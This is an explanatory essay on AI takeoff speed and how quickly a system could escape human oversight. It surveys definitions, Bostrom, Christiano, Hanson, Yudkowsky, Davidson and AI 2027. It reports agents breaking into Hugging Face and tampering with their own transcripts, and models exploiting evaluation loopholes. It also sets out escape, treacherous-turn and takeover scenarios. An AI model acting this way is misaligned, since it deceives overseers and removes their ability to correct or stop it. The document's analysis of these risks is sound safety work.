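# How quickly an advanced AI system could move beyond human oversight

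## What counts as becoming capable and as leaving oversight

People who study AI safety disagree about how much time would pass between an AI system becoming able to escape human oversight and people losing the ability to correct it or switch it off. Estimates range from days to decades, and some writers expect no moment of escape at all. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about how AI research works and partly because they use different start and end points, so definitions matter more here than usual.

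### Models, agents and oversight

The core of a modern AI system is a model, a neural network made of layers of simple calculating units. Training adjusts the strengths, or weights, of the connections between these units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make a model. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm changes the weights when the output is wrong. Post-training then rewards the outputs that developers want and penalises the ones they don't. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Nobody writes its behaviour line by line, and developers cannot always predict what a new one will do.

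A model alone only turns inputs into outputs. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software, known as scaffolding, that lets it plan, pursue a goal over many steps, and act on the world by running code, browsing the web or sending messages. The "system" is the model plus everything around it. The surroundings matter because the same model can do much more with a company's passwords than it can without a network connection.

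Oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system does and to correct or stop it. Developers monitor an agent with automated filters and human reviewers who read what it did and, for many models, the reasoning it wrote beforehand. They limit its access by running it in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and giving it few credentials. They can shut it down by ending the program or cutting power to the chips. They can also retrain it, changing the weights so the next version behaves differently. Shutdown and retraining work only if the developer controls every running copy. Once a developer has published the weights for download, or a system has copied them to a machine elsewhere, switching off the original leaves the copies running.

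### Being able to leave, and leaving

A system counts as capable here if it could leave oversight, whether or not it ever tries. A bank employee may know how to deceive the auditors and never do it. Ability and inclination are also separate in an AI system, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

Researchers try to measure the ability to leave oversight by testing its components. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several, among them copying itself without help, resisting shutdown and improving its own scaffolding. Resisting shutdown is partly a matter of inclination, so it is hard to test ability separately. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates loss-of-control scenarios as only weakly plausible on present evidence, but still recommends monitoring the component abilities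 as models grow more autonomous. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. People may therefore be able to determine when a system became capable only afterwards, if ever.

Loss of control is a state in which one or more AI systems act outside oversight and people cannot readily restore it. Official definitions put the threshold in different places. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), concerns people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under this definition, control can be lost as soon as people can no longer reliably shut a model down, even if it has not yet acted outside oversight. The 2026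 edition of the international report, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), requires that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it be "either extremely costly or impossible". This stricter definition would exclude a system that spread to some rented servers if engineers removed it within a fortnight at modest expense. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, uses grades instead of a single threshold: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

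The Singapore document also counts cases in which people passively cede control. These cases are hard to time because they may not involve an escape or even a system breaking a rule.

### Three intervals

"How quickly" bundles together three stretches of time:

- from a capable system to a much more capable one;
- from a system's first act outside its permitted bounds to the point where the people responsible understand what has happened, which is the detection lag;
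- from detection to either restored control or permanent loss.

The growth in ability depends on the pace of AI research. The detection lag depends on logs, alerts and the attention of tired engineers. What happens after detection depends on where the copies are running, who has the authority to switch those machines off, and how well the system resists.

AI systems can act outside oversight without a loss of control. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, told to work in isolation, coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. They treat it as a warning of a worse outcome, in which more capable systems could keep operating beyond their owners' machines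 and form networks that people struggle to contain.

Adding up the intervals doesn't give a total, because they overlap and because a system might act the week it becomes capable, years later, or never. The intervals also affect one another. If a system leaves oversight and nobody notices for thirty days, then at the present pace of research it will have improved by at most a month's progress. If research is running ten times faster and the system can share in the gains, it will have improved by the equivalent of ten months. A delay in detection that is tolerable at the present pace could therefore be ruinous at the faster one, which is one reason some writers think most of the danger falls in a critical window soon after a system becomes capable.

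### How to measure a takeoff

Takeoff is the growth of AI from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Its speed depends on the start and end points chosen, and writers have chosen very different ones.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff in clock time, from when a machine is roughly at human level to when it reaches strong superintelligence. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes the book's definition of strong superintelligence as intelligence "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries; the categories don't cover a takeoff lasting weeks. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* explains that Bostrom chose these categories because the speed affects which responses are feasible. Governments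 could react to a takeoff lasting decades, and developers could test a series of slightly stronger systems, but neither would be possible in an afternoon.

The starting point is hard to define. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* summarises an argument by Tobias Baumann, who expects AI to pass people in some fields while trailing in others, so that no single date marks "human level". Baumann would instead track the share of economic activity that autonomous AI systems carry out. The starting point is even harder to define for oversight, because the abilities that matter are rather narrow. A system that excelled at hacking and concealment might be capable of leaving oversight while it was still a very poor site manager, and so before it reached the human level from which Bostrom measures takeoff.

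Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test in 2018 that does not rely on any notion of human level. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades. The test does not cover the case in which output never doubles in a year, which *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* labels "no takeoff".

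A fast takeoff on this test would be historically unusual. The *Takeoff speeds report*, by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares how long successive doublings of world output took. Between 1100 and 1913, each doubling took between a third and a half as long as the one before. Since 1913, no doubling has been twice as fast as its predecessor. A jump straight from twenty-year doublings to a one-year doubling would be a much sharper acceleration than any of these, though the research group AI Impacts found that growth may have sped up more than fourfold between doublings around the agricultural revolution.

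"Slow" is a misleading technical term here. A forum discussion, *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, gives an example in which AI can do anything people can, so its output simply adds to human output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 100, total output doubles from 200 to 400 in the year AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output rises from about 1% of human output to 100%, so the total grows from about 101 to 200, and ordinary growth in human output carries it past a doubling. This takeoff counts as slow, even though AI goes from about 1% of total output to half of it in four years.

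Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures a different stretch. The clock starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and stops when that share reaches 100%. Each of those terms has a definition:

- Cognitive tasks are those that people could in principle do remotely, plus the brainwork in physical jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak.
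- Each task has a weight equal to its share of what people earned in 2020.
- "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they gave them priority.
- "Automate" means that enough computing power exists to run AI in place of every worker on the task, so a single brilliant and expensive system doesn't count.

Davidson admits that the 20% mark is a judgement call. One success, such as self-driving cars, could be enough to reach a 5% mark, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it paid for human labour, so automating a fifth of that labour is worth roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson thinks that by the 100% mark there will very likely be AI that could permanently disempower humanity if it wanted to. If so, that AI would arrive during the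 period Davidson is measuring, possibly well before the end.

This also means that Bostrom and Davidson are mostly answering different questions, because the period Davidson considers ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins.

### Growth in ability and growth in effect

Bostrom and Davidson measure takeoff speed by what AI can do, while Christiano's test measures it by AI's effect on the economy. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls these capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff, and describes how either can be fast while the other is slow. AI's abilities might grow quickly while regulation, safety concerns and other bottlenecks delay their use for decades. Or abilities might grow slowly while regulation keeps AI out of the economy almost entirely, until a hostile system seizes power and the effect arrives all at once.

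Physical limits widen the gap between an AI system's abilities and its visible economic effects. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour combined with today's machines, buildings and technology would raise world output only about fourfold, because thinking cannot replace physical work such as construction. Davidson concludes that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous abilities do. Output is therefore a poor warning sign for oversight, since a laboratory could have a capable system in a year when growth figures look ordinary.

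Growth can also be very fast without being concentrated in a single runaway system. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes the view of the economist Robin Hanson, who expects machine intelligence eventually to double the economy every few weeks or months but doubts that any one project would pull far ahead of the rest.

### One invented history on three clocks

In an imaginary world, AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in Year 0 and all of them in Year 10, when it also reaches human level in Bostrom's sense. Eight days later, AI systems working on AI research produce a strong superintelligence. Meanwhile, firms have been adopting AI steadily. World output is 100 in Year 6, 200 in Year 10 and 400 in Year 11.

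This is a fast takeoff by Bostrom's measure, since it took eight days. It is slow by Christiano's measure, because output doubled between Years 6 and 10 before it doubled again in a single year. The takeoff took ten years by Davidson's measure, which is slow compared with his median guess of about three.

Suppose the only change is that cautious firms barely use AI until Year 10, so output grows at 3% a year and reaches only 113 by then. After that they drop their caution, and output doubles within twelve months. AI's abilities are the same on every date as before.

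| Measure | Steady adoption | Adoption held back until Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human level to strong superintelligence | 8 days (fast) | 8 days (fast) |
| Four-year doubling of output before a one-year doubling | Yes (slow) | No (fast) |
| 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 10 years (slow) | 10 years (slow) |

Two people could agree on every event in the first history and still disagree about whether takeoff was fast, depending on which period they measure. The relevant period depends on the task. Engineers trying to regain control of a system that escaped at the start of Year 10 have eight days before a far stronger one exists, while a legislature that began work in Year 0 had ten years.

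### Good's argument and the views that followed

The shortest estimates rest on an idea older than any of these measures, which the statistician I. J. Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

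Four views have developed from that argument or in reaction to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have argued that a single system could improve so quickly that it would outstrip the world's ability to control it within days or weeks. Chan and colleagues take seriously a somewhat slower course, in which AI takes over AI research and goes from human-level ability to far beyond it in months to a few years. Sceptics of both views expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, limited by the speed of institutions and physical work, which would leave people time to adapt and stay in charge. Others, including Kulveit and colleagues, whose work *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites, think that people could gradually lose oversight without any AI system escaping, as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

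## The view that it could take days or weeks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed Good's idea into a detailed argument in late 2008, during a long exchange of blog posts with Robin Hanson. The posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013); "foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly. Bostrom gave the view its best-known form in *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares restated the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

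Days or weeks is the fast end of what Yudkowsky thinks possible. In 2008 he expected programmers to need some years to get an AI to the point where its self-improvement sustains itself. He thought his argument would hold even if the climb in capability from there took two years. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) allows "months or years, or days or seconds" for the climb. He was more confident that the climb would be steep and would happen inside one system than he was about how long it would take.

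### Effort divided by difficulty

In Bostrom's account, a system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6* explains optimization power as the effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter.

The relation has no natural units, so this example uses invented ones. A human-level system has a score of 1. Its developers supply 1 unit of effort a month, and each extra point takes 10 units, so the score rises by 0.1 a month and reaches 2 after ten months. In a second case, copies of the system take over the research at a score of 1. They supply 100 units of effort a month at first, and proportionally more as the score rises. If each point still takes 10 units, the score doubles about every two days and passes 1,000 in about three weeks.

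Suppose instead that the difficulty of gaining a point rises in proportion to the score, with each point requiring 10 units at a score of 1 and 1,000 units at a score of 100. Progress starts at the same pace as in the previous case, but the score then rises by a steady 10 points a month and takes more than eight years to reach 1,000. A three-week takeoff therefore requires both a large increase in effort and a level of difficulty that stays roughly constant while ability rises a thousandfold.

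Bostrom gives reasons why recalcitrance could be low. A single insight might elude programmers for years, and once they found it, "the AI might leapfrog from below to radically above human level", according to *Superintelligence*. A system might also have unused hardware to run on and a large body of human writing to absorb. *Superintelligence 6* calls the argument from hardware and writing weak, since both are one-off gains that developers have probably used up already. The case then depends mostly on optimization power, and therefore on how well a system can improve itself.

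### A system that redesigns itself

Natural selection built brains, and brains produced farming, writing and science, but none of those inventions redesigned the brain. Yudkowsky thinks AI would break this pattern. If programmers ask an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories, and it finds one, it can install the method in its own code and work on the next problem as a better researcher.

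Yudkowsky expected such a self-improvement loop either to stall or to accelerate rapidly. EURISKO, an early program that rewrote some of its own rules of thumb, improved a little and then stalled. A compiler that optimises its own code gets faster once, but repeating the process brings no further gain. Steady, manageable progress would need returns that diminish at just the right rate, which Yudkowsky called an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

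Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes until the team shut it down. If the average had been 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. It doubled this slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. Without that delay, the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. So the speed of a feedback loop depends on how much growth each round produces and how long each round takes.

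Nobody has measured how much an AI would gain by redesigning itself. Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that the gains would be large. Natural selection works by blind trial and error, yet it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If better brains had been getting steeply harder to find, the later step should have taken much longer.

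But the evolutionary record stops at the human level, and the dispute is about progress beyond that. Yudkowsky argued that human thinking has many visible flaws (most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads), so there is plenty of room for improvement. Hanson was unconvinced, because a person can spot a flaw, such as a car's bumper being too heavy, without having any idea how to make a car. I think the evolutionary evidence makes it less likely that progress will stall early, but it is little help in estimating how fast progress would be beyond the human level.

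### Spare hardware and faster thought

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make the improvements it has planned. It then takes over poorly secured computers across the internet, or rents more. Ten thousand times the hardware might make it only ten times faster, but that would cut the fifty years to five, and every later improvement would also run on the added hardware. A program can spread to new machines in minutes, while the brains of human ancestors took about five million years to grow fivefold.

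Extra hardware can also run more copies of the system, each starting with everything the original has learned. Yudkowsky imagines thousands of Einsteins who could pass whole skills to one another. None of this has to wait for new chip factories. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour is better than one that returns a hundredfold in a year, because it compounds to more than six-thousandfold over the same period. A system trying to improve quickly would therefore work on its software first.

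Yudkowsky also argues from hardware speed that a week seems short only by human standards. A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2008 performed two billion steps a second, or about 10<sup>15</sup> sequential steps in a week. The argument is weaker than it looks, because one processor step is far smaller than a thought, and faster hardware doesn't shorten the wait for an experiment's result. Yudkowsky concedes that people who merely thought faster would not amount to a superintelligence.

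### Chimpanzees and humans

A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has broadly similar anatomy, but humans can do far more, such as travel to the Moon. Yudkowsky writes that this "lightly suggests" a threshold at which a few final design changes produce a huge gain in ability. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) describes one version of this argument: if small differences in brain size cause large differences in ability, adding hardware should give developers disproportionately better systems.

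The evidence on brain size is weak. Yudkowsky attributes most of the gap between the species to better algorithms, and notes that brain size among people correlates only about 0.3 with measured IQ. Childhood nutrition or illness may explain some of that correlation. A more careful argument is based on the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. As the brain's algorithms became more efficient, natural selection could have kept ability constant and shrunk the brain to save energy. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so additional thinking must still have been worth the energy it used. This counts against the idea that each small gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware, at least up to the human level.

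Language complicates the comparison with chimpanzees. It let people accumulate the knowledge needed to reach the Moon over centuries and across large populations, which chimpanzees can't do, and a model trained on human writing already has much of that benefit. Yudkowsky replies that people may be barely over the threshold for accumulating knowledge this way, since they still cannot copy a skill from one head to another. Natural selection also differs from AI development because it rewards surviving offspring, and intellectual ability doesn't guarantee many of them. The mathematician John von Neumann, for example, had only one child. Developers reward useful work directly, so they are more likely to find the intermediate steps that evolution skipped.

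### From a fast jump to a decisive advantage

A rapid rise in ability threatens oversight most if it leaves one system stronger than everyone who might stop it. According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a premise of Bostrom's argument is that some superintelligent agent is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition.

When progress is fast enough, a small head start can become such a lead. In the three-week example above, a rival that begins three weeks late is still at its starting level of 1 when the leader passes 1,000. At the developers' original pace, the same head start would put the leader about 7% ahead.

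The leader must also turn its ability into physical power. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, the system learns to predict how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the products to build molecular machinery and then faster computers. Hanson doubted that a week-old program could use a few such proteins to build an industry stronger than the rest of the world's. Specialised AI systems now predict protein structures very well, but this has not led to such molecular machinery, so the later steps must be the hard part of the scenario.

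Hanson also pointed out that if the rise took two years and people noticed after one, they would have a year to destroy the system. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of". A three-week rise would leave people far less time to notice, especially if the system behaved well only until it was strong, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. This is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares think the first attempt must succeed.

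### Hanson's case for many small contributions

Hanson compared the self-improving AI to an imaginary company, UberTool, that improves its tools in private, uses the better tools to improve them again, and eventually emerges suddenly to dominate most industries. The closest real case was Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubts that even a glimpse of modern software would have changed much for the team, because effective tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

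Hanson also found the required growth absurd. By Hanson's estimate, an unimportant AI would have to grow by about twenty orders of magnitude, or more than sixty doublings, before it could take over the world. Sixty doublings in a week would mean one about every three hours. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would increase it only by a factor of a million.

Yudkowsky rejected the estimate. He suggested that, after some years of build-up, two to six orders of magnitude of growth might take the system from its critical point to nanotechnology, with the rest coming later. That is much less growth, but fitting it into a week would still require a doubling every 8 to 24 hours.

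Much of the dispute was about whether gains would stay in one place. Hanson thought they would spread across the AI sector because developers would share standards and components. Yudkowsky thought that AIs with different designs would struggle to trade what they had learned. For example, two of them could look at the same apple and form concepts that neither could pass to the other. Even if they did learn to trade, people would still fall behind, because nobody can install the improvements in a human brain. If gains spread as Hanson expected, there would be no lone winner, but people could still lose oversight.

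Hanson and Yudkowsky both made predictions that have turned out partly wrong. Hanson expected computer emulations of scanned human brains to come first, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading. But Hanson also said that a successful AI would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage", which is a good description of training on the internet. Yudkowsky had no faith in neural networks and expected a few deep insights to matter more than content. He was closer than Hanson on generality, since one model can now write software, translate a letter and explain a tax form.

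### Christiano's case for a mediocre version first

Christiano (2018) gives a different argument for gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds*. It is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. With many teams working on AI, one should therefore build a system that is mediocre at improving AI before any builds one that is very good at it. The mediocre system would already be transforming the economy and military power, so its successor would arrive in a world where progress was already faster and would face rivals nearly as strong as itself.

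Yudkowsky's side can answer with the reactor example. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces an average of 0.9994 more, but grows if the average is 1.0006. Mediocre self-improving systems could likewise stall for years, as EURISKO did, and give little warning of what a slightly better one would do.

This works well for a system improving on its own, but developers also work to improve their systems. A tool that saves every researcher an hour a day speeds up research even if it could never sustain a loop of self-improvement by itself, so research by people and AI together should accelerate before AI can do the research alone. Christiano has the stronger argument on this point, provided that the early tools are useful enough for researchers to adopt.

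*Foom & Doom 1*, a newer defence of the sudden jump, challenges gradualists to name the bottleneck that a smooth takeoff would need, one that lets early systems do impressive work but still holds back superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of experiments. The essay finds no plausible candidate, but it expects a future kind of AI that needs far less computing power to train than language models do. For language models, training itself is an obvious candidate.

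### What carries over to models that take months to train

The AI that Yudkowsky described in 2008 edits its own source code. A modern model's abilities lie mostly in its weights, which nobody can read like an ordinary program, and developers usually get a much better model by training a new one. Long training runs slow the cycle of self-improvement, much as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor. If each round takes three months, ten rounds take two and a half years. To fit ten rounds into three weeks, each would have to take about two days.

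Some improvements don't require a long training run. An AI could rewrite its scaffolding, find more efficient ways to run the existing model, or carry out short rounds of post-training. Together these changes might produce a large gain, but a thousandfold gain from them alone would be extraordinary. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a loop closer to current practice, in which AI systems take over the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing new models. That cycle would still include long training runs.

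The hardware argument still applies, in a changed form. Ordinary home computers are poorly suited to running a frontier model, so an AI that took over the internet would gain less than Yudkowsky supposed. But once training ends, the chips that trained a model can run many copies of it. This makes Bostrom's sudden increase in optimization power easy to picture at a company today, though constant recalcitrance is still an assumption.

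Yudkowsky and Soares use the chimpanzee comparison in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's 2025 online supplement. They argue that nobody knows what carried humans over the threshold to general intelligence, so nobody can tell how close AI is to a similar one. A model three or four times larger might be enough, or progress might require an entirely different architecture. If size is enough, a familiar kind of system could become far more capable during an ordinary training run, even if the loop were slow.

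Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review, objects that the book relies on a scenario in which a single superintelligence improves its own code so much that computing power becomes largely irrelevant, but spends little space defending it. The objection is fair. Not knowing where the thresholds are is a good reason to treat a sudden jump as possible, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

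In 2008, Yudkowsky described what would count against the theory. It would be partly wrong if programmers smoothly raised an AI to average human ability, and more seriously wrong if they then pushed it past the level of a very smart human without the AI gaining insight into its own workings and setting off an intelligence explosion. Language models have so far improved mainly through their developers' training runs, which looks more like the first case than like a machine rewriting itself. A takeoff lasting days or weeks remains possible if training becomes very cheap, if improvements that need no new training are enormous, or if a single training run crosses a threshold.

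## The view that it would take months to a few years

Many researchers think a takeoff could be over within months or a few years, but doubt it could last only days or weeks. They expect progress to stay continuous, with each model somewhat better than the last, but to become much faster once AI systems do most of the research.

Davidson put numbers on this view in 2023. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues turned it into a month-by-month scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), in which superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues urged governments to prepare for such an acceleration. The group of 22 includes Davidson; Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped to found modern AI; OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki; and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. People at AI companies can see evidence that outsiders can't, but they have commercial reasons to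 believe their products will soon be very powerful.

### How AI research could feed on itself

The process begins when an AI company uses its own system for some research tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment or finding the bug that spoiled a training run. This gives the company more research labour than its human staff could supply, and it uses that labour to improve the algorithms, data and code behind the next system. Better software lets the same chips run more copies of a system, or makes each copy more capable. When the company puts the new system to work, its supply of research labour grows again. The next improvement then takes less time, unless the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the supply of labour.

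Some feedback loops of this kind have existed for decades without causing an explosion. For example, faster chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design faster chips. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be different because AI could eventually do nearly all of the work. If AI did half the work on each improvement instantly, research would go only twice as fast, because people would still need as long as before for their half. If AI instantly did 90% of the work, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99% it would go a hundred times as fast. A smooth rise in AI's share of the work can therefore cause a sharp rise in speed as that share nears 100%.

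Like Yudkowsky, Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, because better chips can take years to produce in quantity. But they expect that improving AI will still require long training runs. This is the main reason the process would take months or years on this view, while Yudkowsky thinks it could take days.

They also argue that if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, progress would probably slow dramatically, so a much larger workforce should speed it up. This is a good reason to expect some speedup but a weak guide to how much, because a company puts its first thousand researchers on its most promising ideas, and the next nine thousand have to work on what is left.

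### Twenty million researchers

The automated workforce could be far larger than any human one. Frontier AI companies now employ thousands of people. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day, where a token is a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word. On a set of AI research problems, models produced an average of about 5 × 10<sup>5</sup> tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. Dividing OpenAI's daily capacity by this average gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

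The calculation assumes that a system as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than current systems. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including the part that now serves customers. If an expert-level system needed a hundred times as many tokens for a day's work, the twenty million would shrink to 200,000, still far more top researchers than any company employs. Keeping 99% of the capacity for customers would have the same effect, and both changes together would leave only 2,000.

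In *Continuous doesn't mean slow* (2023), an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Davidson explained why AI workforces could be so large. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Davidson estimated that the chips that trained GPT-4 over about four months could afterwards run it on 300,000 tasks at once. If developers make a model ten times larger and train it on ten times as much data, training takes a hundred times the computing power, but generating each token takes only ten times as much. The chips that trained the new model can therefore run ten times as many copies. Two such steps would bring the number of tasks to 30 million.

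Davidson then imagined that this last model was as good at AI research as the average OpenAI researcher. The company's research workforce would grow from hundreds to tens of millions, although weaker models would have sped up the work before then. Davidson guessed that it could then take less than a year for AI to become able to overthrow humanity easily. In this scenario, the same kind of progress happens much faster, with no break in the trend.

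### Davidson's 2023 model

The model behind that guess treats takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed. Davidson measured the distance in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the quality of algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computing power therefore doubles effective compute. Davidson guessed that training AI to perform all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to perform 20% of them, though anything from 10 to 100 million times as much seemed plausible to him.

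In a simple version of the model, people do all the research and effective compute roughly triples each year, so takeoff lasts about eight years. When Davidson modeled investment and its bottlenecks more carefully, takeoff lengthened to about twelve years. When Davidson let AI take over a growing share of the research, takeoff shortened to about five years. Davidson then ran the model many times with different guesses for each input, and the median takeoff lasted about three years.

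There were reasons to expect either a shorter or a longer takeoff. Automating a fifth of someone's job is difficult because the tasks depend on one another, and firms typically take decades to reorganise work around a new technology. If AI improved too quickly for firms to reorganise, systems that could readily do part of a job might arrive only slightly before systems that could do all of it. But machines may already have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people performed in 1700, when most people farmed, without coming close to automating the rest. AI might likewise take over a fifth of today's tasks by methods that don't extend to the others, so automating those could take longer.

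In a forum post about the draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimated a probability of about 15% that takeoff would last under one year and about 60% that it would last under five, assuming continuous progress. After allowing for sudden jumps and for delays that the model leaves out, Davidson put the probability of under one year at about 25%. These estimates measure takeoff from the point at which AI could readily automate 20% of tasks in the whole economy. Davidson expected AI to have automated more than 20% of AI research by then. If takeoff is measured from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks instead, the probability that it lasts under a year falls to about 10%.

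The model's shortest takeoffs were only partly due to rapid AI research. In many of those runs, the gap was small and a company could cross it quickly by using a much larger share of the world's chips for one training run. Companies have since spent heavily on computing power, so they may have less room for such a jump.

With its original inputs, Davidson's model predicted human-level AI in about 2040, but computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that updated inputs bring the date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The model also predicts a faster takeoff if human-level AI is easier to build. Davidson calculated that if building human-level AI took a hundred-thousandth of the computing power in the main estimate, the chance of a takeoff under one year would rise from about 25% to about 40%.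 If human-level AI does arrive this decade, the higher figure is probably more relevant.

### How much progress an explosion could bring

Davidson's 2023 work mostly concerned the approach to human-level AI. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated what would happen after AI had taken over AI research entirely. They thought there was about a 60% chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time. A year of progress here means the amount made in a year at the recent pace, including the gains from additional chips.

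The estimate depends on the initial boost from automation, how quickly further gains become harder, and how far software is from its limits. That distance affects both the size and length of an explosion, because even very rapid progress ends early if little is left to improve.

According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems in 2023 could complete only those AI research tasks that take a person seconds. Three years later, the best systems complete tasks that take human experts hours to days. If AI improved that much again within a year, a company's staff would have little time to learn how one generation of systems behaved before they had to supervise a much stronger one.

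### The AI 2027 milestones

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sets out the numbers behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It assumes that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 and estimates how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence with no increase in the computing power used for training. The superhuman coder can do the coding work of a company's best engineer thirty times faster, and the company can run thirty times as many copies of it as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power.

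The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best people at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. After that comes a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the company's typical one. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over human professionals at every cognitive task. For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how long people would need without help from AI, and how much AI would speed up the work.

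| Milestone | Median date | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Speed of software progress compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | | 2,000 times |

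At five times human speed, the four years of work in the first step would take about ten months. But the speed would rise towards 25 times human speed during the step, and Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. Their simulation therefore put the step at about four months. If the speed instead rose only when AI reached each milestone, all the steps together would take about two years.

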